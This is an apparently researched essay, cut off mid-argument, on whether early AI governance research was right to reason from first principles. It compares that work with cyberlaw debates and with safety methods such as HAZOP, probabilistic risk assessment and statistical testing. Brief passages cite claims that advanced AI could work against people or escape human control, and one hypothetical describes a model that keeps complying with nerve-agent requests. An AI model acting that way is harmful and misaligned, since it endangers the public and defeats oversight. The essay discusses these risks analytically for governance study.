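# Did the Novelty of Advanced AI Justify First-Principles Governance Research?

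## What did first-principles research on AI governance look like?

AI governance is the study of the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). It emerged as a research field in the mid-2010s, when a small group of researchers, many of them at the University of Oxford, began to ask how the world should prepare for AI systems far more capable than any that existed. They could not observe such systems, so they reasoned from the properties they expected the systems to have.

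People have argued ever since over the choice to work from first principles. Its defenders say no earlier technology resembled AI closely enough to teach much about governing it. Critics say the hard problems were old, institutional ones that safety engineers and scholars of regulation had worked on for decades in aviation, medicine and nuclear power.

*First-principles research* derives governance proposals from the expected properties of a technology rather than from the record of how governments and companies handled earlier technologies. *General-purpose AI* means an AI model that can do many different tasks, including ones its developer did not plan for. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction.

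### The people and the money

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines might exceed human intelligence and why people might then fail to control them. The institute later housed a Governance of AI Program under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Much of the field's money came from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, where Luke Muehlhauser led the work on AI governance. Muehlhauser wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that the grants began in about 2015. He made them from a longtermist standpoint, which gives great weight to how present choices affect the far future, and he guessed that only a few thousand people would call themselves primarily longtermist. The period covered here runs from Bostrom's book to about 2022, just before governments began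 in earnest to write rules for general-purpose AI.

### The vector field paper

The clearest example of the method is *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018). They wrote the first version in 2016 and published the final one as a chapter in an Oxford University Press collection in 2020. They assume, without argument, that superintelligence will arrive this century. They use the term to mean general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities and can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. They suggest that readers who think this assumption is mistaken can treat the rest as an intellectual exercise.

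Giving policy advice for such a world is difficult because people disagree about what policy is for. Bostrom and colleagues try to get round the disagreement. Let *X* be the weight a person gives to some policy goal under present conditions, and let *Y* be the special circumstances that superintelligent AI would bring. The researcher looks for a function *f*_Y such that *f*_Y(*X*) is the weight the same person should give the goal once *Y* holds. A socialist and a libertarian start from very different values of *X*, but if *f*_Y moves both of them the same way, the researcher can recommend the change without first deciding which of them is right. The approach is named after the vector field, which in mathematics attaches an arrow to every point of a space. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow gives the direction in which a position should shift.

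The simplest *f*_Y adds a constant, so that everyone should care about the goal somewhat more than before. A more complicated one changes what the goal means, because some kinds of inequality may stop mattering while others start to. According to the paper, the method fails if AI has a different implication for every ideology, since *f*_Y would then be only a lookup table, with no general lesson. The paper also excludes patterns that nobody could want as a general rule. If *Y* gave every actor more reason to attack every other, "attack more" would be a regularity in *f*_Y but not a recommendation.

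From thirteen special circumstances they derive twelve "desiderata", or desirable qualities of policy, grouped under efficiency, allocation, population and process. One example concerns economic equality. If one or more governments paid each of the world's 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year, the total would be about $304 trillion. That is between two and four times world output in 2017, which was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for differences in prices. If superintelligence multiplied output by 50 to 75, to about $6 quadrillion, the same payment would cost 5 percent of output.

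A committed egalitarian already supports the payment at 2017 levels of output. Someone who cares only slightly about the poor rejects it at those levels but can accept it once it takes 5 percent of output, or a tenth of one percent in a still richer world. So *f*_Y raises the priority of a universal minimum for almost every value of *X*. The exception is *X* = 0, because an actor who gives no weight to other people's welfare will pay nothing however rich the world becomes. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in such a rich world, raising the average level of altruism matters less than making sure it does not end up at zero. They call having at least a little altruism "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematician's symbol for a very small quantity.

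The argument is valid, but it depends entirely on the growth assumed in *Y*. The world economy would have to double about six times to grow that much. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take some two hundred years. The paper instead relies on the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that the economy might double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence. It does not discuss who would collect and distribute the money, although tax authorities and aid agencies have a good deal of experience with this. It leaves concrete proposals to further research.

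Bostrom and colleagues' discussion of coordination failure shows more of what the method leaves out. Developers who race to be first may invest less in safety research and refuse the delays that testing requires. Bostrom and colleagues therefore infer a need for what they call conditional stabilization, the ability to prevent a catastrophe in time if one would otherwise follow. That might take a single decision-making authority for the whole world, intensive global surveillance, or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. More modestly, they also recommend improving existing forms of international cooperation. The passage cites four works. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote three of them, including a formal model of an AI race, and the fourth is a blog essay. It cites no research on arms control, or on industries where regulators have had to stop competing firms from skimping on safety.

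The paper still starts from existing ideas, since the *X* in its function is whatever people already believe about policy. It takes the idea of a veil of ignorance from the political philosopher John Rawls, evidence on the distribution of capital income from the economist Thomas Piketty, and support for individual rights from the United Nations human rights treaties. It also acknowledges other work on AI governance. Early on, it states a belief that superintelligence would raise problems different in many respects from those that dominate discussion of nearer-term AI, and shortly afterwards it lists work on autonomous weapons, surveillance, algorithmic fairness and domestic regulatory frameworks.

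First-principles thinking is one of the twelve desiderata. Bostrom and colleagues argue that customary assumptions may stop applying during the transition to superintelligence, which would make it more important for leaders to be able to look at the situation afresh. They add that leaders could instead draw on an "extremely wide and diverse experience base", but their own paper relies much more on first-principles thinking than on experience.

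### The 2018 research agenda

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda of 53 pages and 118 footnotes, shows what the group behind the vector field paper thought worth studying. Dafoe wrote it to introduce researchers to the field. He said that leaders of governments and firms were asking for guidance, but "scholarly attention to the AI revolution remains negligible". To motivate the work, he asked the reader to imagine that a year from now a leading laboratory sees a breakthrough coming, and that within another 6 to 24 months it could build systems with superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion or military strategy. He named four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe: entrenched totalitarian rule, war between great powers, AI systems at odds with human values, and a slow erosion of values as everyone adapts to competition.

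The word "negligible" has drawn some of the criticism. Dafoe was writing about advanced AI, by which he meant systems substantially more capable than those of 2018. He described the systems of the day as narrow, because each could solve a particular problem well but could not generalise as a person can. Few scholars outside his circle were writing about the governance of anything more powerful. Whether existing scholarship on other technologies might apply is a separate question.

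Dafoe divides the field into three clusters and explains them by analogy with building a city. The *technical landscape* corresponds to the price and strength of steel, and covers what AI could do, when, and how much it would cost to make it safe. *AI politics* corresponds to the quarrels among property developers, residents and businesses, and covers domestic politics, the international economy and international security. *AI ideal governance* corresponds to the master plan, and covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate well enough.

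The first cluster is supposed to supply the foundation for the other two. For example, Dafoe proposes to study a "safety production function", which relates inputs such as money, talent and testing time to the safety of the resulting system. He groups opinions about this function by how hard they expect safety to be. If safety is easy, it adds perhaps 1 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a system. At medium difficulty it adds 10 to 100 percent, and in the hard case more than 100 percent. Ordinary institutions may be enough if safety requires a modest sacrifice in performance and a small lead over rivals brings little profit or power, but extreme measures may be needed if the sacrifice is steep and the reward for being ahead is large. This is first-principles research because it derives the kind of governance needed from an expected property of the technology.

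Other scholars had evidence on one question in the middle band of that scale. Dafoe lists the view that companies lack the right incentives at first but acquire them after a few accidents, through consumer pressure, lawsuits and regulation. Historians and scholars of regulation can investigate whether accidents have that effect in other industries, but Dafoe cites none of them in that passage.

How typical is the omission? The distribution of pages and footnotes gives a rough answer.

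| Part of the agenda | Pages | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | 15–33 | 68 |
| – AI safety | 25–33 | 31 |
| Domestic and mass politics | 34–39 | 8 |
| – Public opinion and regulation | 39 | 1 |
| International political economy | 39–41 | 6 |
| International security | 41–47 | 12, plus five recommended works |
| AI ideal governance | 48–51 | 3 |

Dafoe devotes more than six pages to international security, but the only subsection with regulation in its title is a single paragraph that also covers public opinion. Its one footnote refers to a study of what American intelligence knew before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The paragraph discusses regulation mainly as something that an alarmed public might push governments into too hastily. Dafoe adds that questions of domestic politics matter less if human-level AI is only ten years or so away.

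Dafoe draws a little more on safety engineering. Most of the 31 footnotes in the part on AI safety cite papers on machine learning or writing on superintelligence. Two cite classic studies of accidents in older technologies: Scott Sagan's history of close calls with American nuclear weapons, and *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complex and tightly coupled systems will sometimes fail whatever their operators do. Dafoe uses both to argue that accidents happen, but does not discuss the practical methods that engineers in those industries use to analyse hazards or test for them.

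Footnotes are a crude measure, since one may hold a single reference or half a dozen, and Dafoe warns that the agenda is neither comprehensive nor authoritative and strays beyond his expertise. Still, the imbalance is too large to be explained by the counting method. It reflects his choice of history more than a lack of interest in it. For international control of AI, he draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the World Trade Organization, the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. His precedents come largely from diplomacy and arms control, and they do not include agencies that license drugs or certify aircraft.

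### Evidence on the other side

Dafoe wanted AI governance researchers to learn from other fields, which weakens the charge that the group ignored what others knew. In a footnote on near-term security, he suggests studying how companies in other industries set up self-governance schemes and why those schemes succeeded or failed. He thought this especially relevant because AI companies were already introducing similar measures. He is blunter about designing institutions. Political scientists have long studied constitutions, voting rules and checks on power, and he urges AI governance researchers to learn from them and recruit them, "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". He also admits that hardly anyone had yet applied those disciplines to AI.

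Miles Brundage, a member of the circle whom both Bostrom's group and Dafoe thank for his help, completed a doctoral dissertation on the responsible governance of AI at Arizona State University in 2019 that is hard to describe as first-principles research in any sense. He took his framework from responsible innovation, an older body of research on how scientists and funders can anticipate the social effects of a new technology and respond to them before the technology spreads. He tried out methods from that tradition on AI, including scenario planning and structured questioning of experts.

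Muehlhauser also fits the critics' account only in part. He recommended that people who wanted to do research in the field study, among other things, how high-stakes industries practise "defense in depth", the use of several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster. His footnote cites literature on nuclear reactors, chemical plants, aviation, spacecraft, surgery, mining and oil rigs, among many others, and sketches seventeen possible layers for AI projects. He also reports that the vast majority of his grants for AI governance had gone to people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism. But the research since 2015 that he lists as having taught him most about the subject consists of forecasts of AI progress and economic growth, work on the supply chain for computer chips, and a book by Hanson about a future economy of emulated human minds.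 By his own account, the older safety literature he recommended to others was not among the main influences on his thinking.

By 2020, Dafoe expected little from detailed plans. He predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI drawn up many years ahead was almost guaranteed to fail, and he estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research lay in things other than its written findings. He put more weight on building a network of competent, trusted people who could adapt their knowledge in a crisis. As a comparison, he cited the early efforts to control nuclear weapons, whose course had depended on personalities and misunderstandings that nobody could have foreseen. By then he also wanted a broad field with close ties to social science and policymaking, and he warned against an isolated one. On this view, a thin record of policy proposals does not count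 heavily against the field, but a field that values expertise above findings has more reason to recruit people who already have that expertise.

### The dispute over intermediate goals

After about six years of funding, the group still had trouble agreeing on what to do next. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that the field lacked "strategic clarity" about intermediate goals, meaning steps that would clearly improve the odds that very powerful AI turns out well. He had spent hundreds of hours on the subject with other veterans of the field, but they disagreed about which goals would do more good than harm, and even about whether faster or slower progress in AI would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. He suspected that agreement had declined over the preceding few years. Several people, including him, had tried to resolve these questions through research but made little progress. He advised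 newcomers who wanted to try it to gain experience in government or at a leading AI company first.

A commenter who had helped governments with long-term decisions found this surprising. The commenter thought that almost nobody had done such work, that it was not especially difficult, and that any serious attempt would have left traces, such as a list of plausible goals, scenarios of the near future, tabletop exercises, or assumption-based planning, in which planners list a plan's assumptions and ask what would happen if they proved false. The commenter had seen very little of this. People at several of the field's research centres had said that policy research was not happening or was some other organisation's job.

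The commenter also gave an example of a reasonable intermediate goal, which is that people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions when the time comes. Specific policies follow from this goal, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy software and, if regulation comes, an expert-led approach that sets required outcomes. The commenter wrote that arriving at these had "not been difficult" and that anyone attempting more should know how planners handle long-term decisions in other fields, from forestry to risk management.

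Muehlhauser conceded that little such work was under way at any given time. But he said that people had done a fair amount of it in private over the years, and that it had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already lean towards its conclusions. He added that there was no consensus even on the goal of making government wiser about AI. Some of his colleagues thought it might do harm, while others thought it harmless but unlikely to be decisive. The commenter was glad the work existed, asked for more of it in public, and refined the goal, saying that officials need good incentives and room to act as well as knowledge.

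The commenter asked whether a step would be useful across many possible futures, as planners commonly do when they cannot predict. Muehlhauser was deciding where to spend money and wanted goals that would make a large difference to one particular outcome, which is a much harder standard to meet. His reply does not show that established planning methods had failed, because by his own account the people using them had disagreed about how important the goals were and about underlying views of the world. The commenter's example does not show that those methods would have satisfied Muehlhauser, either. Outsiders could not judge the private work, and specialists in planning or regulation had no opportunity to correct it.

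## When does a new technology justify starting afresh?

Whether AI governance researchers needed specialists in older technologies depends partly on how much AI differs from those technologies. Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet about two decades earlier, and enough time has passed to show that some of them were wrong.

### The law of the horse

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, a talk at a University of Chicago conference, the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook (1996) argued that the law of cyberspace was not a real subject. He recalled a former dean of the law school who was proud that it offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Courts hear many cases about horses, involving sales, races, kicks and veterinary care, but Easterbrook argued that students who read only those cases would learn little law. He thought that even students who planned to go into the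 horse trade would do better to study property, commercial transactions and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence).

He also doubted that lawyers could predict technology. He expected what he knew about computer networks to be out of date in five years, if not five months, and called his own predictions about them worthless. He mostly advised doing nothing and letting people make their own arrangements or, failing that, continuing to apply existing rules.

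Easterbrook, however, wanted to repair existing law before applying it to computers. Copyright law was still unsettled on photocopying. Nobody could say how many journal articles a researcher might copy for later use, and the Supreme Court had split four to four on a case about such copying. While still working from established law, he also proposed a new institution for the internet, in which each file would carry machine-readable terms for copying and payment, chosen from perhaps twenty standard sets. He based this on the general principle that people can bargain their way to good arrangements if their rights are clear and bargaining is cheap.

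*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) still makes much the same argument, that forecasts of technology are unreliable and that early legislation has hidden harms such as biased enforcement and regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the firms they regulate. It concludes that the law "must not chase" technology. Both works are mainly about what lawmakers should do. A mistaken research paper does much less harm than a mistaken statute, so the argument is weaker against studying possible futures than against legislating for them. It is still a reason to be wary of policy proposals that rest on forecasts.

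Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, was in the audience. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) accepted Easterbrook's standard, that a specialised subject should "illuminate the entire law", and argued that the internet met it. In his account, four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the physical world as people find it. Online, the architecture is software and hardware, which he calls "code". For example, America Online let only 23 people into a chat room. Users were likely to take the limit as a fact about the place, although a programmer could just as easily have chosen 230.

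Governments can take advantage of this by arranging for a restriction to appear in code. People may then not realise that the government is regulating them, and officials avoid the political backlash. Lessig thought lawyers should worry about this offline too, but that the internet made the problem easier to see. "I am not defending the law of the horse," he wrote in the published version of *The Law of the Horse*. He claimed only that the internet in particular had something to teach. Neither he nor Easterbrook thought novelty alone justified a separate field.

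### Features and uses

Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, extended the argument from the internet to robots in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). He argued that a technology has "essential qualities" that distinguish it from earlier technologies and lead to particular legal puzzles. Robots can do physical harm and behave in ways nobody anticipated, and people tend to treat them as social beings. Their unpredictability causes trouble for tort law, which generally makes people liable only for injuries they could have foreseen. If a robot's behaviour surprises even its maker and owner, the person it injures may have nobody to sue. Calo suggested that courts might have to give foreseeability a smaller role.

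*Technological exceptionalism* is the view that some technologies differ enough from others to need their own legal treatment. Under Calo's fairly demanding test, a technology is exceptional if its spread requires systematic change to laws or institutions to preserve, or where necessary replace, an existing balance of values. A few new statutes are not enough, since dozens of American states already had laws about robots. The test also does not require the legal order to collapse, which some early writers about the internet had expected when they described it as a separate sovereign that no existing legal system could govern.

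Calo's historical candidates include radio, for which the United States created a separate commission in the 1920s, and the railway, which hastened the use of negligence as a measure of liability. The railway is a weak example of starting afresh, because judges were making much wider use of an idea that, as Calo acknowledged, had not been invented to deal with railways.

Calo was also cautious about forecasting. He contrasted himself with the social scientist Herbert Simon, who in the 1960s expected computers to do almost everything people can but did not expect the economy to need new theories. Calo, by contrast, assumed modest technical progress and large social effects. Bostrom and colleagues made bold assumptions about both, so they had more ways to be wrong.

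In *The Path of Robotics Law*, a reply to Calo, Balkin (2015) rejected the idea that technologies have essential qualities. He argued that people keep finding uses that designers did not intend, and that the features that seem most important change with those uses. In 1991 an observer might have said that the internet essentially let people cross borders at will, send information cheaply and stay anonymous. By 1999 it was clearer that states could control traffic and that people had overestimated the anonymity. By 2008 the internet's most prominent feature seemed to be how cheaply it let people organise. Balkin pointed out that Calo had drawn up his own list of the internet's qualities with more than two decades of hindsight.

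Balkin added that the features of a technology that matter to lawyers depend on the rules already in place. Physical harm stands out with robots because American judges had earlier limited liability for purely economic losses from digital technology, and Congress had given online services various immunities. Under different rules, lawyers might have seen less difference between a robot that breaks someone's leg and a program that empties a bank account.

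His objection is serious for research on technology that does not exist yet, because its uses are even harder to foresee than its features. But some foresight is still possible. Balkin agreed with Calo that robots and AI would strain legal ideas about fault because nobody can always predict what they will do, and both could see this without knowing what people would use the systems for.

Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, tried to refute exceptionalism with historical evidence. She reasoned that if a technology's features force the law to change, the same sequence of events should follow wherever the technology arrives, and she found that it does not. The United States largely shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, while other countries hold a platform liable once it knows about unlawful content. The United States also granted a patent on the OncoMouse,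 a mouse engineered to be prone to cancer. Canada's Supreme Court refused one, although the two countries' patent laws are worded almost identically.

This is good evidence that technology does not determine law. It is weaker evidence against Calo, because he measured change against an existing balance of values, and countries can start from different balances. Jones herself accepted that researchers can reasonably identify a technology, a social problem associated with it and a legal change that would help. She was also right to ask who benefits from calling something new. She described a 2016 workshop on autonomous systems where industry representatives pointed out that cars already had cruise control and could park themselves, implying that driverless cars were not really new and so did not need new rules.

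### New technology and new governance problems

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses observed that technological change often leads to legal problems but that some technologies produce no litigation. In *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), she argued that technology is usually a poor target for regulation and that regulators should look instead at sociotechnical change, meaning change in what people do and how they deal with one another as a technology spreads. Matthijs Maas applied this approach to AI in *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2022), asking when and why a use of AI changes social practice enough to justify new rules. On this view, a technically unremarkable product may need new rules because of how millions of people use it, while a scientific breakthrough may need none.

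A technology can be new without posing a new governance problem, though people often confuse the two kinds of novelty. A governance problem is new only if existing rules, institutions and methods cannot deal with it without substantial change.

Internet domain names show that a new technology can raise an old problem, in this case people grabbing names that others have made valuable. In the mid-1990s, the first person to ask for an address could have it, and people claimed the names of well-known companies and politicians. An address that appeared to belong to Bill Clinton's 1996 campaign led to a satire of it. Easterbrook noted that trademark law already discouraged this. A firm cannot acquire a trademark just by filing for one, but must use the mark and keep using it. States also refuse to register a company under a name that another company has taken. Domain names worked across borders,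 but so did telephone numbers, and the telephone system avoided duplicates.

A familiar problem may still be unsolved. Photocopiers raised a familiar question about fair use, and judges still disagreed about it some twenty years after the Supreme Court split over it. So if critics show that AI raises a familiar problem, researchers should look at the older work first, but the critics still have to show that it contains a solution. Even then, applying the solution may take new expertise. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, argues that regulators can learn from the past because new technologies pose problems similar to those they have long dealt with. But he also thinks regulators need stronger technical capacities and, most of all, people who understand the new technologies.

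### Four questions

Asking what a technology changes helps to decide whether a governance problem is new. *Regulation of technology overview* (2015) summarises Friedman (2001) as distinguishing three possibilities: technology can change the cost of breaking or enforcing a rule, the facts that justify the rule, or the facts that the rule implicitly assumes, so that its categories stop making sense. The case for starting afresh is strongest in the third. Easterbrook treated cheap copying online as an example of the first, a change in cost that might call for more prosecutors but not for different law.

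Together these arguments suggest four questions to ask of any research that sets older methods aside:

1. Is the new feature real, and could researchers have foreseen it when they did the work?
2. Does the feature defeat an assumption on which an existing method depends?
3. Would adapting that method have cost more than building a new one?
4. Did the new work produce something that the older literature would not have?

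The question about foresight guards against crediting researchers with knowledge that came later, a mistake Balkin accused Calo of making about the internet. To show that an assumption has failed, someone has to name both the method and the assumption, not just say that AI is general-purpose or improves quickly.

Comparing the drawbacks of starting afresh with those of adapting existing work is harder, because nobody can observe how the approach researchers did not choose would have turned out. *Structuring Techlaw* (Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard, 2021) discusses three ways to respond when the law is uncertain: extend existing law by analogy, write new law, or reconsider the whole legal regime. Each takes time and expertise, and each may have side effects. A fair comparison has to include the years newcomers spend rediscovering what specialists know, and the work of adapting old methods to a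 technology they did not fit.

If the feature does not exist, or does not undermine any of the older method's assumptions, the method still applies and there is no reason to replace it. If an assumption has failed but the method is easy to repair, researchers should repair it. What the work produced is a separate question, because research can yield something valuable even if it looked unwise at the outset, or nothing even if it was a reasonable gamble.

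### An example: keeping children from pornography online

One of Lessig's main examples was the sale of pornography to children. In a shop, he wrote, a child can hardly hide being a child, even with a false moustache or stilts. A website in the 1990s had no easy way to tell whether a request came from a child or an adult.

The feature was real, and Lessig did not have to foresee it because he was describing a network that people already used. He did not think it was permanent, because in his view cyberspace "has no nature" and programmers can redesign it. The feature also undermined an assumption behind laws against selling pornography to minors, which relied on sellers being able to recognise a child easily. Lessig read the Supreme Court's decision in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) to mean that checking age online was so burdensome that the constitution did not allow the government to require it.

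Adapting existing law still looked less burdensome than replacing it. Lessig described a browser that would signal to websites that the user was a minor and keep other personal details private. Sellers would then know which customers were minors, so a ban on sales to them could work much as it did in shops. Alternatively, adults could carry digital certificates, but these might also reveal citizenship or residence, making it easier for governments to restrict much more than pornography. Lessig thought the signal for children would always be less restrictive. He offered his examples to show what was possible, so how the burdens compare remains a matter of judgement. But either design would have been a much smaller change than treating the internet as a separate sovereign.

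Lessig's comparison of the two designs was new, since it depended on a close study of how the internet worked. His broader idea, that the design of a place can regulate the people in it, was older. He cited Robert Moses's bridges on the way to Long Island, which Lessig said kept out buses and the Black passengers who relied on them. He conceded that the internet differed only in degree. As Jones notes, the political theorist Langdon Winner had used the same bridges to make a similar point about two decades earlier. The online sale of pornography justified studying the new technology closely and finding a new way for sellers to learn a buyer's age, but it did not justify a new body of law.

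## What did older safety methods assume that advanced AI breaks?

Engineers who certify aircraft, reactors or medical devices normally know what the product is for, and they know either how often it fails or why it fails. They expect the design to stay as they approved it and the product not to work against its own safety features. Defenders of first-principles research say that general-purpose AI violates all of these assumptions, so researchers could not have used the older methods unchanged. This is the best argument for starting afresh, because each assumption is one that a particular method relies on, and anyone can check whether the method fails without it.

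### Claims that frontier AI is different

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) states the position most fully. The paper has 24 authors, who worked at universities, think tanks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, three companies with a stake in how governments would regulate them. It describes three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, during development or after release. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use. And models spread quickly, because people publish, copy or steal them.

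Anderljung and colleagues conclude that these problems make regulating frontier AI "fundamentally different from the regulation of other software". They compare frontier AI with software and most other AI, which leaves open whether it differs as much from drugs or reactors. The remedies they propose include safety standards, registration and licensing, which governments already use for drugs and reactors. Their argument was also partly a forecast. They wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear capable of severely threatening public safety, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might be.

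In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) write that advanced AI "far outstrips other technologies" in its potential to act and come up with ideas without human direction, improve at explosive speed, work against people and cause irreversible damage. They do not compare it with any particular technology on these points. In the same passage, they recommend drawing on how governments oversee other dangerous technologies, and they later borrow the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, from aviation, medical devices and defence software.

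In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball tentatively concludes that existing law is reasonably suited to self-driving cars, robots and drones. He also expects prosecution after the fact to remain the main way to deal with illegal uses of AI. But he thinks governing the development of frontier software will require something "qualitatively different" from the way governments handled the major technologies of the past fifty years, if the software gains the capabilities many in the industry expect. His reasons are that it could do any mental task a person can do at a computer, that anyone can copy it without limit, that it gets cheaper very fast, and that researchers do not understand how it works. He imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law dealt only with uses, the police would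 have to pursue each fraud separately, while the developer would have little duty to prevent the next one.

### A stated use and a clear boundary

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a standard way to find out what could go wrong in a chemical plant. A team takes each part of the plant and writes down what the designers intended, for example that coolant should flow through a pipe at a certain rate. The team then applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to that intention. For "no flow", the team might identify a closed valve or a failed pump as the cause, then ask what would happen next and what would prevent it. Hazard analysis under ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guidance on writing safety into standards, likewise starts from a product's intended use.

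HAZOP cannot begin without a design intent, and a general-purpose model has hardly any. Its developer may offer it as a chatbot, an interface that other companies build on, or a free download, and may never hear of most of the products that contain it. The same output can also be harmless in one use and harmful in another. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of copywriting, which can help a company with its internal messages or a propagandist with disinformation. They leave narrow models out of their proposals because targeted laws can deal with harms that developers intend or can foresee. For example, a drug-discovery system produced more than 40,000 candidates when researchers asked it for poisonous molecules, but anyone who builds a system for that purpose intends or can foresee the harm.

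The critics can reply that safety engineers have never relied only on a product's stated use. Guide 51 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Doctors prescribe drugs for conditions that regulators haven't approved them for, and electricity has no list of permitted uses.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) provides a way to judge between these arguments. It works through the risk-management cycle in ISO 31000 and classifies each unsolved problem as a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established frameworks, or poor implementation of an agreed practice. Existing frameworks already call for organisations to consider foreseeable misuse, but most do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The paper therefore puts this problem in the last class, which favours the critics.

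Ziosi and colleagues class unclear system boundaries as a conflict with established frameworks. An engineer has to know where the system ends and who is responsible for each part. But one company may both develop a model and sell products that use it, while its customers retrain the model for their own purposes and so become developers too. There is no standard method for listing these dependencies or dividing the responsibility.

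Ziosi and colleagues describe how Wisakanto and others (2025) adapted hazard analysis to start from what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and then trace how each could lead to harm. Much of the rest of the adapted method comes from aerospace and nuclear safety. The lack of a defined purpose therefore justified some new work, but not discarding hazard analysis. It may be a bigger problem for law, since much of European product regulation depends on an "intended purpose".

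### Failure data or an understood mechanism

Regulators in older industries often set numerical limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear regulator regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can show that a design meets such a limit by counting failures in service or calculating from how the parts work.

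There is little data on how often frontier AI systems fail. Public databases of AI incidents depend mostly on voluntary reports and tend to contain the incidents that attracted attention. The safeguards are also too new for anyone to know from years of experience how often they fail, as a plant operator knows how often a relief valve sticks.

Researchers also have a poor understanding of how large models work. Bengio and colleagues write that developers can still test them only by trial and error. Anderljung and colleagues point to abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Persian, though they acknowledge that other researchers dispute this. They also mention a user who found, years after OpenAI released GPT-3, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction, a fault that an engineer who understood the model's workings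 could have predicted.

Nuclear engineers, however, were also short of failure data. By the early 1970s no American commercial reactor had released large amounts of radiation in an accident, so there was no accident rate to measure. The US government commissioned the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study calculated the probability of accidents that had never happened from the probabilities of smaller events that had, a method that became known as probabilistic risk assessment.

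It combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. For illustration, suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, and the containment building fails once in 10. If these failures are independent, all three happen together once in a million reactor-years.

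Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty, and the regulator then withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months after the withdrawal, a small loss of coolant and mistakes by the operators led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had identified both as important sources of risk. Regulators used the method more widely after the accident.

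A lack of accidents alone did not make older methods useless, since engineers developed one of the best-known methods because they had too few accidents to count. But Rasmussen's team had records of how often pumps and valves failed and understood how a pump cools a reactor, whereas nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates.

Researchers have partly got round this by applying the trees to events outside the model. Ziosi and colleagues describe a framework by Murray and others (2025) for estimating the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. The analyst splits a typical attack into steps, which for ransomware aimed at small firms might include collecting email addresses, writing convincing messages and producing the malware. The analyst then estimates how often each step succeeds without AI, uses test results to estimate how much AI changes that, and combines the estimates.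 Researchers have applied the framework to nine kinds of cyber risk.

The method is most convincing for crimes that people already commit, because past cases provide data about the individual steps. It has much less data to draw on for the risk that people lose control of an AI system, which Ziosi and colleagues note has no relevant history.

### What 30,000 successful tests would prove

Testing might seem to offer a simpler answer. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives a dangerous response less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95 percent confidence, *n* has to be large enough that a model failing once in 10,000 times would get through without a failure no more than 5 percent of the time:

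0.9999^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ 29,956.

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials needed if none fail. If one fails, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in all to support the same claim.

A language model can answer thirty thousand test questions in an afternoon, but the calculation holds only if the trials are independent and drawn from the same mix of requests the model will receive in use. Tests of a general-purpose model meet neither condition.

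Nobody knows before release what mix of requests a model will receive, and the mix changes afterwards. Suppose one request in 100,000 asks for help with making a nerve agent, and the model always complies. A random sample of 30,000 requests has about a 74 percent chance of containing no such request. The model would also meet a target of one failure in 10,000 requests, since its overall failure rate is a tenth of that. If people then learn that the model complies, and these requests rise to one in 1,000, the failure rate becomes ten times the target, although the model has not changed. A rude answer and a recipe for a nerve agent also count equally towards the average if the developer classes both as failures.

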